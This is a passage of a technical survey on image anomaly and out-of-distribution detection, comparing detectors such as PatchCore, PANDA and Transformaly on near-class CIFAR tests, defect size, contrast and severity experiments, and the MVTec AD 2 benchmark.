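Fort and colleagues' detector learned from 100 labelled classes. Mirzae and colleagues applied the near test to detectors trained only on normal images. In their CIFAR-10vs100 test, a detector trains on one CIFAR-10 class and must then distinguish new images of that class from images of the "closest" CIFAR-100 class.

Mirzae and colleagues tested several detectors that were strong at the time. The simplest compares an image's pretrained features with those of its nearest normal neighbours, as PatchCore does, but uses one vector for the whole image. PANDA and MSAD first adjust the pretrained features using the normal images. Transformaly combines pretrained features with a teacher-student comparison, and CSI trains a network from scratch. Their own method also trains on artificial near-anomalies from a diffusion model. The table gives AUROCs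 in percent. The middle column shows the main result, and the last column shows the same test with a different choice of anomalous class.

| Detector | Other nine CIFAR-10 classes | CIFAR-100 class with the lowest AUROC | CIFAR-100 class chosen by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.5 | 58.5 | 74.1 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 76.1 | 84.3 |
| PANDA | 96.2 | 76.8 | 83.2 |
| MSAD | 97.2 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
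| Transformaly | 98.3 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| Mirzae and colleagues | 99.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |

PANDA, MSAD and Transformaly score 16 to 19 points lower in the second column than in the first. On some pairs, AUROC falls close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With cats as the normal class and foxes as the anomalies, PANDA scored 50.0% and MSAD 52.9%.

The size of the fall depends on how "closest" is defined. In the main test, the closest class is the one on which the detector did worst. Mirzae and colleagues ran each detector against all 100 classes and kept the lowest AUROC, so the table's first column is an average over nine classes and its second is a minimum over 100. The minimum would be lower than the average even if every class were equally hard. For example, if a detector's true AUROC were 90% against every class, the measured values would scatter with a standard deviation of about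 1.5 points under the bell-curve model used earlier, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. The lowest value would typically be around 86%, so chance alone would produce a fall of about four points.

The selection also includes anomalies that aren't close in meaning to the normal class. The hardest anomaly for MSAD and Transformaly was "cloud" when they were trained on airplanes and "sea" when they were trained on ships. Airplane photographs contain a lot of sky, so these results probably reflect backgrounds more than objects. The hardest class is also chosen separately for each detector, so the detectors aren't all tested on the same anomalies. With ships as the normal class, the hardest anomaly was "bridge" for PANDA and "pickup truck" for CSI.

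The last column of the table is a better guide. Here Mirzae and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the candidate anomaly classes, ran it on the normal images and picked the class it most often mistook them for. This gives every detector the same anomalies, and the detectors' scores don't affect the choice. PANDA's drop shrinks from 19.4 points to 13.0, MSAD's from 17.7 to 11.8 and Transformaly's from 16.0 to 13.0. So selection exaggerated the effect, but most of it remains, which shows that these detectors are worse at telling similar classes apart.

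Mirzae and colleagues' own method also keeps its lead, though not on every class. With trucks as the normal class and pickup trucks as the anomalies, its AUROC was 77.0%, slightly below MSAD's 78.3%. Fort and colleagues found that the labels of these two classes overlap, so a better detector may have little room to improve.

### Generated images and finer categories

Mirzae and colleagues also tested detectors on artificial anomalies, in CIFAR-10-FSDE. They stopped the training of a diffusion model early, so that it produced images close to the normal class but visibly wrong. PANDA's AUROC was 57.7%, Transformaly's 75.0% and CSI's 87.4%. Their own method reached 96.4%, but they had trained it on images from the same kind of generator, so it could have learned to detect the generator's artifacts instead of learning more precisely what normal images look like.

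In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) show how much a detector can gain from being fitted to the same outlier dataset it is tested on. They used classifiers trained on labelled data and fitted an OOD score to examples of outliers in two ways. In the first, they fitted the score to half the images of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it to several outlier datasets and tested it on one it had never seen. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, a linear score on the network's features had an AUROC of 94.5% the first way and 74.7% the second. A formula that needed no outliers reached 80.8%, so fitting made detection of new outliers worse. Most of the fitted score's apparent skill came from recognising a particular dataset.

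The same doubt applies to Fort and colleagues' AUROC of 98.7%, which their detector reached after seeing a single example of each CIFAR-10 class. The doubt is somewhat weaker for Mirzae and colleagues' method, which still scored 95.1% on images from a different type of generator, a GAN. The next best detector, CSI, scored 83.1%. However, Mirzae and colleagues describe these GAN images as full of artefacts, so they are a poor substitute for faint anomalies, and the comparison with real CIFAR-100 classes is stronger evidence for the method.

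They also used datasets of aircraft models, car models, white blood cells and types of weather, whose classes are already similar. One class counts as normal and the rest as anomalies, so nobody selects the hardest class.

| Detector | Aircraft | Cars | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 64.6 | 66.5 | 50.4 |
| PANDA | 77.7 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| MSAD | 79.8 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Transformaly | 84.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
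| Mirzae and colleagues | 88.7 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

These AUROCs are again well below the 94% to 99% that the same detectors reach on ordinary CIFAR-10, so the choice of the worst class probably doesn't explain the whole drop. CSI, the only detector here without pretrained features, does no better than guessing on blood cells. The aircraft test could have been even harder, but Mirzae and colleagues kept only ten models, each from a different manufacturer, because they found the aircraft so similar.

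Similar categories aren't always hard to separate. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Transformaly's AUROC was 97.8% and PANDA's was 95.3%. Mirzae and colleagues count this dataset among the standard tests, although two bird species seem about as close in meaning as two aircraft models. The scores are probably high because ImageNet contains many birds, so the pretrained features already separate the species. If so, how close an anomalous class is to the normal one can depend on the network, as it can for defects.

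### When the anomalies look more normal than the normal images

Mirzae and colleagues report an average AUROC of 50.0% in the CIFAR-10vs100 test for DeepSVDD, an older detector that learns to map all normal images close to a single point. The ten AUROCs behind that average range from 17.2% to 34.0%, with a mean of 25.0%. Perhaps they replaced results below chance with 50%. The original AUROCs show that DeepSVDD consistently gave the anomalies lower anomaly scores than the normal images. The anomaly class it detected worst was "plain" for eight of the ten normal classes, and "cloud" or "mountain" for the other two. Pictures of plains and clouds are smooth and simple, so this may be the same effect that made blurred photographs score lower than sharp ones in Yamaç and colleagues' experiment.

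An AUROC below 50% is called score inversion. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Test* that inversion can make a class-split test meaningless. They study the reverse of the usual design, with nine classes pooled as the normal data and the tenth as the anomaly. The normal data then include so many kinds of object that the tenth class may lie among them. Its images can easily be closer to their normal neighbours than an oddly lit or posed normal image is to its own.

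To measure this, they define neighbourhood class leakage. Take an image $i$ with label $y_i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal N_k(i)$ in the chosen feature space, and count the share that have a different label:

$$\ell_k(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in \mathcal N_k(i)}\mathbb 1[y_j\ne y_i].$$

The dataset's leakage $L_k$ is the average of $\ell_k(i)$ over all images. It is 0 if every image's neighbours belong to its own class. If ten classes of equal size were mixed at random, it would be about 0.9.

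They also define two measures of failure. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 50%. Direction instability is $1-\max(n_+,n_-)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, $n_+$ is the number with an AUROC clearly above 50% and $n_-$ is the number clearly below. It is 0 when all the classes are clearly on the same side of 50%, and 0.5 when they split evenly between the two sides. It can exceed 0.5 when some classes are too close to 50% to count on either side.

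Ascárate and colleagues tested three classical scoring methods: distance to the nearest neighbours, Isolation Forest (which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest) and Local Outlier Factor (which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours). They applied each to raw pixels and to the codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), then averaged the results. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

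| Dataset and features | Leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, VAE codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each row has 30 results, one for each combination of the ten held-out classes and three scoring methods. One of the 30 was inverted on Fashion-MNIST pixels, compared with 13 on CIFAR-10 pixels.

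Reversing the scores, so that low means anomalous, corrects an inverted result only if the anomaly is known in advance, which it isn't in a factory. On CIFAR-10, high scores indicate an anomaly for some held-out classes and low scores do for others, so reversing the scores corrects the results for the second group but inverts them for the first.

Ascárate and colleagues say that leakage predicts this instability. It does across datasets, since CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, have both high leakage and frequent inversion, but the comparison covers only three datasets. Leakage also doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows of the table. The VAE codes of Fashion-MNIST leak slightly less than its pixels but produce seven times as many inversions, so low leakage doesn't guarantee a stable test.

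The experiment also leaves out the features that current detectors use. CIFAR-10 classes are badly mixed in pixel space, but they can't be badly mixed in the features of Fort and colleagues' transformer, which classified 98.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the labels. Leakage would surely be much lower in those features. Ascárate and colleagues could have used the same code to measure whether inversion disappears too, particularly in features never trained on the dataset's labels. Until somebody does, their results are strong evidence against class-split tests of pixel-based or VAE-based detectors, but weaker evidence against those of PANDA or Transformaly.

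A factory that trains one detector per product is also less likely to have this problem, because photographs of one kind of pill under the same lamp vary far less than photographs of nine classes of everyday objects. Sharing one detector between many products is closer to the situation in *Testing the Test*.

### Scores with current networks

The near tests have become easier as pretrained networks have improved. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted detectors to features from DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. They did not fine-tune the networks or give the detectors class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC with the large network was 94.3%. In 2021, before Fort and colleagues' transformer,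 the best detector had reached about 85%.

Network size matters a good deal. In the opposite direction, with CIFAR-10 as normal, the AUROC was 86.4% for the small DINOv3, 92.3% for the medium one and 97.0% for the large one. The medium version of the previous generation, DINOv2, reached 95.2%, so a newer network isn't always better. Barkley and colleagues also shrank all the images to the lowest resolution among the datasets and then enlarged them again, so that a detector couldn't identify anomalies by a difference in sharpness.

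Detectors that use the class labels do slightly better still. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), an autonomous AI research system devised a detector with an AUROC of 97.5% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, up from 95.9% for the earlier method it set out to improve. CIFAR-10 was still the hardest of the six outlier datasets, as the AUROC on each of the other five was at least 99.9%, rounded to one decimal place. As detectors improve, the mislabelled and overlapping images that Fort and colleagues found probably make up a growing share of the errors, so a further gain of half a point might reflect CIFAR's labels more than better detection.

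Strong pretraining accounts for much of this. In *RankOOD* (2025), standard methods that take their scores from an already trained classifier still reach near-OOD AUROCs of only about 88% to 90% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for CIFAR-100.

These numbers can't be compared with the 90.0% that Mirzae and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10vs100, because Barkley and colleagues treat all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal and all of CIFAR-100 as outliers, including the easy classes, while Mirzae and colleagues pair one normal class with the single class that is hardest to tell apart from it.

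The aircraft and car tests allow a direct comparison with a newer network. *GeneralAD* (Sträter, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on distorted DINOv2 features. With the large network, its AUROC was 94.6% on aircraft, about six points above Mirzae and colleagues' result, but 87.3% on cars, 3.5 points below theirs.

Better features don't help every detector. When Sträter and colleagues replaced the original vision transformer in Transformaly with the medium DINOv2, Transformaly's AUROC on aircraft fell from 84.0% to 82.3%. The same change raised their own detector's aircraft AUROC from 85.4% to 93.4%.

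### Do the results carry over to defects?

Mirzae and colleagues tested the same detectors on the real defects of MVTec AD, and the ranking changed. PatchCore had an AUROC of 67.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10, far behind the others, but reached 99.6% on MVTec AD. Transformaly fell from 98.3% to 87.9%. Mirzae and colleagues' own method, which was clearly the best on CIFAR-10vs100, scored 86.4% on the defects, slightly below PANDA, MSAD and Transformaly. Someone who chose a detector for a factory by its near-class results would have passed over PatchCore, which did best on the real defects.

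This makes sense given how the detectors combine their scores. A fox among dogs differs from the normal images over most of the picture, while a scratch affects only a few patches. PatchCore relies on its highest-scoring patch, which works well for the scratch but poorly for the fox, because even a normal photograph of a dog is likely to contain some patch of background that the memory bank lacks. For the same reason, Sträter and colleagues had to adjust their detector to average the scores of all 1,369 patches for object classes but only the ten highest for industrial defects.

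Changing the features can also improve detection on one dataset while worsening it on another. SimpleNet, the detector that adds noise to patch features, normally uses an older type of network to extract them. When Sträter and colleagues replaced that network with DINOv2, SimpleNet's AUROC rose from 83.6% to 88.7% on aircraft but fell from 99.6% to 97.7% on MVTec AD.

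## Experiments that vary the size, contrast or severity of a defect

A fox differs from a dog in shape, colour and background all at once, so we can't tell from a detector's AUROC on foxes which of these differences matters. A controlled experiment keeps the product and the camera fixed, changes one property of the defect in steps and measures detection at each step. For example, a pill factory could photograph pills with cracks of twenty different widths to find the width at which detection starts to fail. Comparing two datasets can't show this, because they differ in products, lighting and training images as well as in how faint their defects are.

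Real cracks rarely come in evenly spaced sizes, contrasts or severities. Researchers therefore draw artificial defects into images, or shrink the images so that the same defect covers fewer pixels.

### Contrast

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, altered MRI scans of healthy brains. They scaled brightness to between 0 and 1, placed a disc with a radius of 20 pixels at a random spot in each test image and varied the disc's brightness from 0 to 1. The disc covers about 1,260 pixels, or 2% of the image, which is large compared with a hairline crack, so only its brightness makes it hard to find.

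In place of an autoencoder's output, they first used a blurred copy of the original healthy scan, which imitates a network that removes every anomaly but loses fine detail. Each pixel's score was the absolute difference between the altered scan and the blurred one. Pixel average precision fell sharply for discs with a brightness between about 0.2 and 0.6, even when the blur was slight. The average brightness of the brain in these scans is 0.446, so the discs that were hard to detect were about as bright as ordinary tissue.

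Inside the disc, the score is roughly the difference in brightness between the disc and the tissue it replaced. Elsewhere, the score is the reconstruction error, which is largest along edges. If a disc of brightness 0.50 covers tissue of brightness 0.45, its pixels score about 0.05, so a healthy edge that the blur has changed by 0.1 scores higher. Texture hardly mattered, since shuffling the pixels inside the disc, which destroys the anatomy there, gave about the same precision as filling it with a flat grey of 0.44. This may not apply to PatchCore, which compares patch features instead of the brightness of single pixels.

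Meissen and colleagues then trained real networks. Those with larger codes did slightly better when they reconstructed the healthy scan, because their output was sharper. But in practice a network has to reconstruct the scan with the disc in it, and there the autoencoders with larger codes did worse. Performance dropped the most for the network with the sharpest output, because it copied the disc too. Its precision stayed high for very bright discs but fell quickly for darker ones.

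Later work on brain scans describes the same problem. *IterMask3D* (2025) presents it as a trade-off between missed tumours and false alarms. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of research since 2018, concludes that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better detection.

A uniform grey disc doesn't look much like disease, and Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that their anomalies don't represent all real ones. The experiment shows which kinds of anomaly one scoring method misses, but not how many lesions it would miss in a hospital's patients.

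### Size and image resolution

Suppose the factory photographs each pill at 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, but the detector works on a copy shrunk to 256 × 256. Each new pixel then covers about 7.8 × 7.8 old ones, so a pit 16 pixels across shrinks to about two. If the detector computes one patch feature for each 8 × 8 block of new pixels, the pit fills only about 7% of a block.

A scratch two pixels wide shrinks to about a quarter of a pixel. Since a pixel has only one value, resizing averages the scratch with the surface beside it. A scratch that was 40 grey levels darker than the pill becomes a line about 10 levels darker, or fainter if it straddles two pixels. Once a defect is narrower than a pixel, shrinking it further reduces its contrast. At 512 × 512, the same scratch would be about 20 levels darker than the pill, and the pit would fill about a quarter of a patch.

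Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect by running eight detectors at three input sizes on 12 kinds of product. Eight of the products come from Real-IAD, which has small defects. The others come from BTAD, which includes a product with unusually large defects, and VAD, which consists of production data. The table gives AUROC and then PG2, both in percent. Reverse distillation is a teacher-student method in which the student reconstructs the teacher's features from a compressed summary.

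| Detector and dataset | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, Real-IAD subset | 83.4 / 15.9 | 91.4 / 39.0 | 94.4 / 56.6 |
| PatchCore, BTAD | 93.1 / 50.9 | 95.5 / 67.3 | 95.9 / 75.5 |
| PatchCore, VAD | 79.4 / 11.8 | 88.0 / 16.5 | 88.7 / 21.0 |
| Reverse distillation, Real-IAD subset | 86.6 / 27.7 | 93.2 / 46.3 | 94.9 / 51.1 |
| Reverse distillation, BTAD | 93.2 / 64.5 | 94.3 / 67.7 | 82.8 / 64.0 |
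| Reverse distillation, VAD | 81.8 / 12.9 | 84.7 / 20.1 | 69.8 / 8.8 |

All eight detectors had a higher AUROC on Real-IAD's small defects at 512 pixels than at 128. The higher resolution matters more for the factory's workload than one would expect from AUROC, since PatchCore's PG2 rose from 15.9% to 56.6%.

Reverse distillation gets much worse on BTAD and VAD at 512 pixels. Baitieva and colleagues attribute such losses to large defects that the feature extractor doesn't process properly. Enlarging the image also enlarges the defect, so each receptive field may cover only a piece that looks normal, as with the capsule's missing print. PatchCore doesn't show a similar drop, but its VAD result isn't a fair comparison because Baitieva and colleagues trained the 512-pixel version on only a quarter of the images to fit it into memory.

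Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection*, tested resolutions up to 2,048 pixels on the three Real-IAD products with the smallest average defects (bottle caps, mints and USB adaptors). PatchCore's AUROC rose from 84.6% at 256 pixels to 91.4% at 512. They cut larger images into tiles and used their own system, HiAD, which adds a low-resolution view of the whole image and blends features from several resolutions. With HiAD, PatchCore reached 95.5% at 1,024 pixels and 98.4% at 2,048.

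Most of the gain over 512 pixels came from working on full-resolution tiles, each with its own memory bank, rather than from HiAD's low-resolution view and blending. When Zhang and colleagues removed both additions, PatchCore still reached 97.3% at 2,048 pixels. The gain also outweighed a drawback of the finer grid, which gives a good product more patches that might score high by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also built a test set with artificial small defects. They enlarged photographs from MVTec AD with a neural network, shrank real defects from the same dataset to no less than 16 pixels across, and blended them into the normal images. They inspected each image and threw out any with colour bleeding or blurred boundaries. A detector might still respond to traces that people can't see, such as a mismatch in sharpness between the defect and its surroundings. Such traces probably don't explain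 why higher resolution helped, because PatchCore's AUROC rose from 84.0% at 256 pixels to 91.3% at 512, almost exactly as it did on the physical defects of Real-IAD.

Processing images at higher resolution takes longer. PatchCore with HiAD took 2.5 seconds per image at 2,048 pixels on one graphics card and 10 seconds at 4,096, which is too slow for many production lines. The improvement in detection can also be modest. On MVTec AD 2, where defects may also have low contrast and the lighting varies, going from 512 pixels to the original resolution with HiAD raised PatchCore's AUROC from 70.8% to 76.7%.

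### Probability-of-detection curves

AUROC doesn't tell an engineer how long a crack has to be before an inspection will probably find it. Engineers who examine welds, aircraft and bridges without damaging them, a practice known as non-destructive testing, answer that question with a probability-of-detection curve. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, describe how to draw one:

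1. Collect defects of known size $a$ and record whether the inspection found each one.
2. Fit a curve for the probability of detection $p$. A common choice is
$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln a,$$
where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ take the values that make the recorded hits and misses most likely.
3. Find every other pair of values that fits almost as well, meaning that twice the difference in log-likelihood is at most 5.99. Draw all their curves and take the lowest one at each size. This gives a lower confidence bound.

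The fitted curve reaches 90% at the size $a_{90}$. Since $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$, $\ln a_{90}=(2.2-\beta_0)/\beta_1$. Engineers usually quote a larger size, $a_{90/95}$, where the lower bound reaches 90%. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* defines $a_{90/95}$ as the size for which there is 95% confidence that the probability of detection is 90%.

To meet this standard for a single size without fitting a curve, an inspection would have to find 29 defects out of 29. A method that finds 90% of defects has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 in a row, and a chance just above 5% of finding 28. Fitting a curve pools evidence across sizes, but a US military handbook still recommends at least 60 defects.

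The curve also depends on the threshold. A detector that flags everything finds defects of every size, so *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) states that $a_{90/95}$ values are comparable only at the same false-alarm probability.

Tyystjärvi, Virkkunen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated defect detection in digital radiography of aerospace welds using deep learning*, trained a network on X-ray images of welds with labelled flaws, mostly gas pores. In the worst of five tests, each on about 500 flaws, $a_{90/95}$ was 0.6 mm, with one or two false calls per 10 cm of weld. Their way of resizing the images may have helped. They inverted each image so that flaws were bright, then kept the brightest pixel in each block of four instead of averaging the block, so a flaw one pixel wide didn't fade into the metal around it.

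Kompanets and colleagues tested a network trained on labelled cracks in steel bridges. They used 239 photographs in which an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel. Detection improved with resolution, and the network did better than published estimates for human inspectors on cracks shorter than 150 mm. However, an inspector had found and marked every crack, so the test leaves out cracks that inspectors miss, and the marks may have helped the network detect the cracks it was tested on.

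Even a good curve of detection probability against defect size can hide differences in contrast between defects of the same size. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), the smallest flaws that one inspector could detect in images of welds ranged from 15 to 40 microns, largely because the welds varied in thickness and thicker metal makes a flaw harder to see.

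Both networks learned from labelled defects, so their curves don't apply to normal-only detectors. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) comes closer to what a factory with only good pills would need. Deng used 120 real production images of small point defects, taken with three optical methods, and set each threshold at the 142nd-lowest score from 150 good images. This gives at least 95% confidence that no more than 10% of future good parts will trigger an alarm, provided conditions stay the same.

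At these thresholds, PatchCore found between 13% and 35% of the point defects, depending on the optical method, although its AUROCs were between 75% and 89%. A similar detector with DINOv2 features found between 57% and 71%, with AUROCs between 93% and 97%. The AUROCs include other types of defect, which may explain part of the gap between them and the detection rates. On one optical method, the DINOv2 detector's detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% depending on which good images Deng used to train it and to set the threshold, while its AUROC changed by only about 0.6 points. A stricter false-alarm limit requires more good images. A factory would need at least 299 to claim a limit of 1% with the same confidence, because with fewer images, even the highest score could too easily fall below the required threshold.

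Deng also checked whether the highest-scoring patches were at the defect. For the DINOv2 detector on the same optical method, an alarm overlapped the defect in 68.7% of the images. When he replaced each defect's outline with one from another image, the figure was still 68.0%. The detector might have been responding to something else in that part of the image, or the defects might tend to occur in the same place. Overlap alone therefore doesn't prove that the detector found the defect, which matters for any detection curve that counts overlaps as hits. For a detector similar to PatchCore on a separate set of magnetic tiles, the difference was much larger, with 26.0% overlap for the correct outlines and 5.8% for the swapped ones.

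Deng recorded the area and contrast of each defect but didn't use them to estimate a minimum detectable size. Each optical method had 33 to 46 point defects, fewer than the 60 recommended for each curve.

### Severity

A factory may also want the worst defects to get the highest scores, so that inspectors see them first. In *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors score defects this way, using six datasets with ordered levels of severity. For industrial products, level 0 is normal, level 1 defects are easy to repair, level 2 defects have some economic impact and level 3 defects have a high economic impact. The detectors were trained only on level 0.

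The main metric was the C-index, the share of image pairs from different severity levels in which the more severe image has the higher score. Like AUROC, it is 50% for random scores. But normal images count as a level, so with four levels of equal size, a detector that separated normal from defective images perfectly and ranked the defects at random would get 75%. PatchCore's C-index of 80.4% on products from MVTec AD, where its AUROC was 99.1%, therefore overstates how well it ranked defects by severity.

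Cao and colleagues then replaced the severity levels with levels based on defect area. PatchCore's C-index rose to 87.2%, and all seven conventional detectors in this comparison agreed better with area than with severity, on both MVTec AD and VisA, another inspection dataset. A detector that scores larger defects higher suits a factory where longer scratches are worse, but it is dangerous when the defect is a severed electrical wire, which can make the whole product useless even though it covers few pixels.

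The severity levels are partly subjective. For the industrial products, Cao and colleagues assigned a level to each type of defect by hand and left out types they weren't sure about. A faint scratch and a deep one can therefore have the same level, and another factory might rank the types differently. Some of the disagreement between scores and severity may come from these labels.

The chest X-rays have more direct labels, because their severity levels depend on how much of the lung COVID-19 has affected. PatchCore's C-index was only 60.9% and the best conventional detector's was 67.0%, which suggests that area isn't all that matters. Mild cases can appear as a faint haze, so low contrast may cancel out the advantage of a large area.

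Many factories tolerate minor flaws. When Cao and colleagues counted the mildest anomalies as acceptable during testing, most detectors performed worse because they often gave minor and serious anomalies similarly high scores. Raising the threshold to accept minor flaws would therefore let serious defects through too.

Cao and colleagues also had general-purpose AI models from 2024 rate severity after comparing each image with three normal ones. GPT-4o ranked severity better than PatchCore on MVTec AD, with a C-index of 83.5%, but it was worse at finding defects on VisA, where its AUROC was 79.3% and PatchCore's was 93.3%. Cao and colleagues suggest using a conventional detector to find defects and a general-purpose model to rate their severity. This could move a severed wire to the top of an inspector's list, but only if the detector had flagged it.

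## Benchmarks of real defects, and tests with changed lighting or viewpoint

Most of the experiments on size, contrast and severity used a few products or artificial defects. Public benchmarks contain real defects on many products. Researchers test nearly every new detector on the same few datasets, so the scores also show how the field has progressed.

The machine-vision company MVTec released MVTec AD in 2019. MVTec's *Datasets For Your Research* describes it as more than 5,000 high-resolution images in fifteen categories of object and texture. Each category has about 240 training images of good items and a test set of both good and defective ones. VisA, released in 2022, has 9,621 images of good items and 1,200 of defective ones, covering 12 objects. Real-IAD, the source of the small defects in the resolution experiments, has about 150,000 images of 30 objects, according to *Learning Topology-Aware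 Representations via Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation* (2026).

### How the older benchmarks became too easy

By 2025, scores on MVTec AD and VisA were close to the maximum. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retrained a detector from the previous year and got an image AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 98.9% on VisA. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, note that the leading detectors often differ by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO, so random variation in training can decide which ranks first. When Liang and Osorio Rivera trained a simplified version of INP-Former five times, its AU-PRO had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is larger than many of those gaps.

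The images are also unusually uniform. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022), a survey, criticises MVTec AD for overly consistent lighting and too neatly aligned products. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *SuperAD* that most defects in the older datasets are large and near the centre of the picture. A near-perfect average score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find faint defects.

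Liang and Osorio Rivera found that only 63.6% of the 250 defective MVTec AD images with the smallest defects scored above a threshold set two standard deviations above the mean for good test images. This figure probably understates the detector's performance, because they pooled all 15 categories and some products may get lower scores than others, whether good or defective. Within each category the AUROC was at least 97%, so a separate threshold for each product would probably catch many more of these defects.

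### Eight harder products and secret labels

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues built MVTec AD 2 to make differences between detectors visible again. It has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs (plastic sleeves that hold screws in a wall) and walnuts. Liquid in the vials refracts light, and the cans and sheet metal reflect it. The wall plugs and walnuts lie in overlapping heaps, and the edge of the image cuts some of them off. Defect-free fabric comes in many textures, and defect-free jelly has no fixed arrangement of ingredients, so a detector has to learn a much wider range of normal images than for a centred pill.

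Some of the defects look almost normal because they change very few pixels. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, bits of plastic in the rice cover less than 0.1% of the image. Others have little contrast. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the defects on the cans as barely visible to the human eye.

The training images all have regular lighting, but the test images don't. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, explain that each product has four to six lighting conditions, which include underexposure, overexposure and additional lamps. There are three test sets:

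- The public set has published labels and several lighting conditions.
- The private set has secret labels and the same lighting as the training images.
- The private mixed set shows the same scenes as the private set, but with the lighting drawn at random from all the conditions.

Since the scenes are the same, a difference between a detector's scores on the two private sets comes from the lighting.

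Researchers get a score on the private sets by uploading their detector's output to MVTec's evaluation server. The 2025 challenge limited each account to two uploads a week. These rules make it harder to tune a detector to the test defects, but they don't prevent it completely, since SuperAD used the labels of the public set to choose its threshold for each product.

Like MVTec AD 2, *ISP-AD* is a response to overly clean images. This dataset of screen-printed surfaces has small, low-contrast defects within patterns that legitimately vary.

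### Scores up to 2026

In the first tests on MVTec AD 2, no detector averaged 60% AU-PRO. EfficientAD, a fast teacher-student detector, reached 58.7% and PatchCore 53.8%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the false-positive limit for these figures as 0.05, but it was almost certainly 0.3. The best PatchCore result that Liang and Osorio Rivera list at 0.05 is 41.9%. SuperAD's 60.5% was also measured at this stricter limit, so its lead over PatchCore is nearly 19 points, rather than the seven or so found by comparing it with 53.8%.

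The yearly Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection challenge ranks detectors by pixel F1 instead:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, counted over all the pixels of a product's test set. Unlike AU-PRO, F1 requires a yes-or-no decision about every pixel, so a detector with good scores and a bad threshold does poorly. PatchCore's F1 was only 3.7% on the private set, and the best of the early detectors, MSFlow, had 21.8%. The winner of the 2025 challenge, ISVL, reached 53.8%, and 51.4% with mixed lighting. In May 2026, SuperADD, a successor to SuperAD and an entry in VAND 4.0 (2026), raised these to 57.4% and 54.4%. The server is still open, so later entries may have scored higher.

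Results differ greatly between products, which the average does not show. Each cell in the table gives F1 in percent, first with regular and then with mixed lighting.

| Product | PatchCore | ISVL (2025) | SuperADD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | 0.3 / 0.1 | 17.0 / 9.2 | 11.6 / 0.4 |
| Fabric | 11.5 / 9.8 | 85.0 / 81.8 | 88.5 / 86.1 |
| Fruit jelly | 8.7 / 8.2 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 67.8 |
| Rice | 3.8 / 4.2 | 66.3 / 66.9 | 73.8 / 74.3 |
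| Sheet metal | 1.8 / 1.1 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 55.7 / 55.5 |
| Vials | 2.3 / 2.2 | 44.0 / 42.1 | 64.4 / 63.5 |
| Wall plugs | 0.0 / 0.0 | 12.0 / 6.2 | 26.4 / 18.4 |
| Walnuts | 1.2 / 1.3 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 70.9 / 68.8 |

SuperADD does best on fabric, where one of the defects is a whole piece of cloth laid on top of the material, and worst on the cans. Roming and colleagues report that it also locates even very small anomalies in rice and walnuts, but often misses thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, a single hair in the jelly and missing pieces of wall plugs. This fits the earlier evidence that contrast and context matter as well as size. For example, a tiny bit of plastic may look quite unlike the grains of rice around it.

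The wall plug results come closest to showing how subtlety affects the detection of defects in a single product. SuperADD's F1 for wall plugs was 79.2% on the public set and 26.4% on the private one. Roming and colleagues attribute the drop to subtler defects in the private images and to fewer defective pixels, which would lower precision even if the detector worked equally well. Because the labels are secret, outsiders can't separate the two causes.

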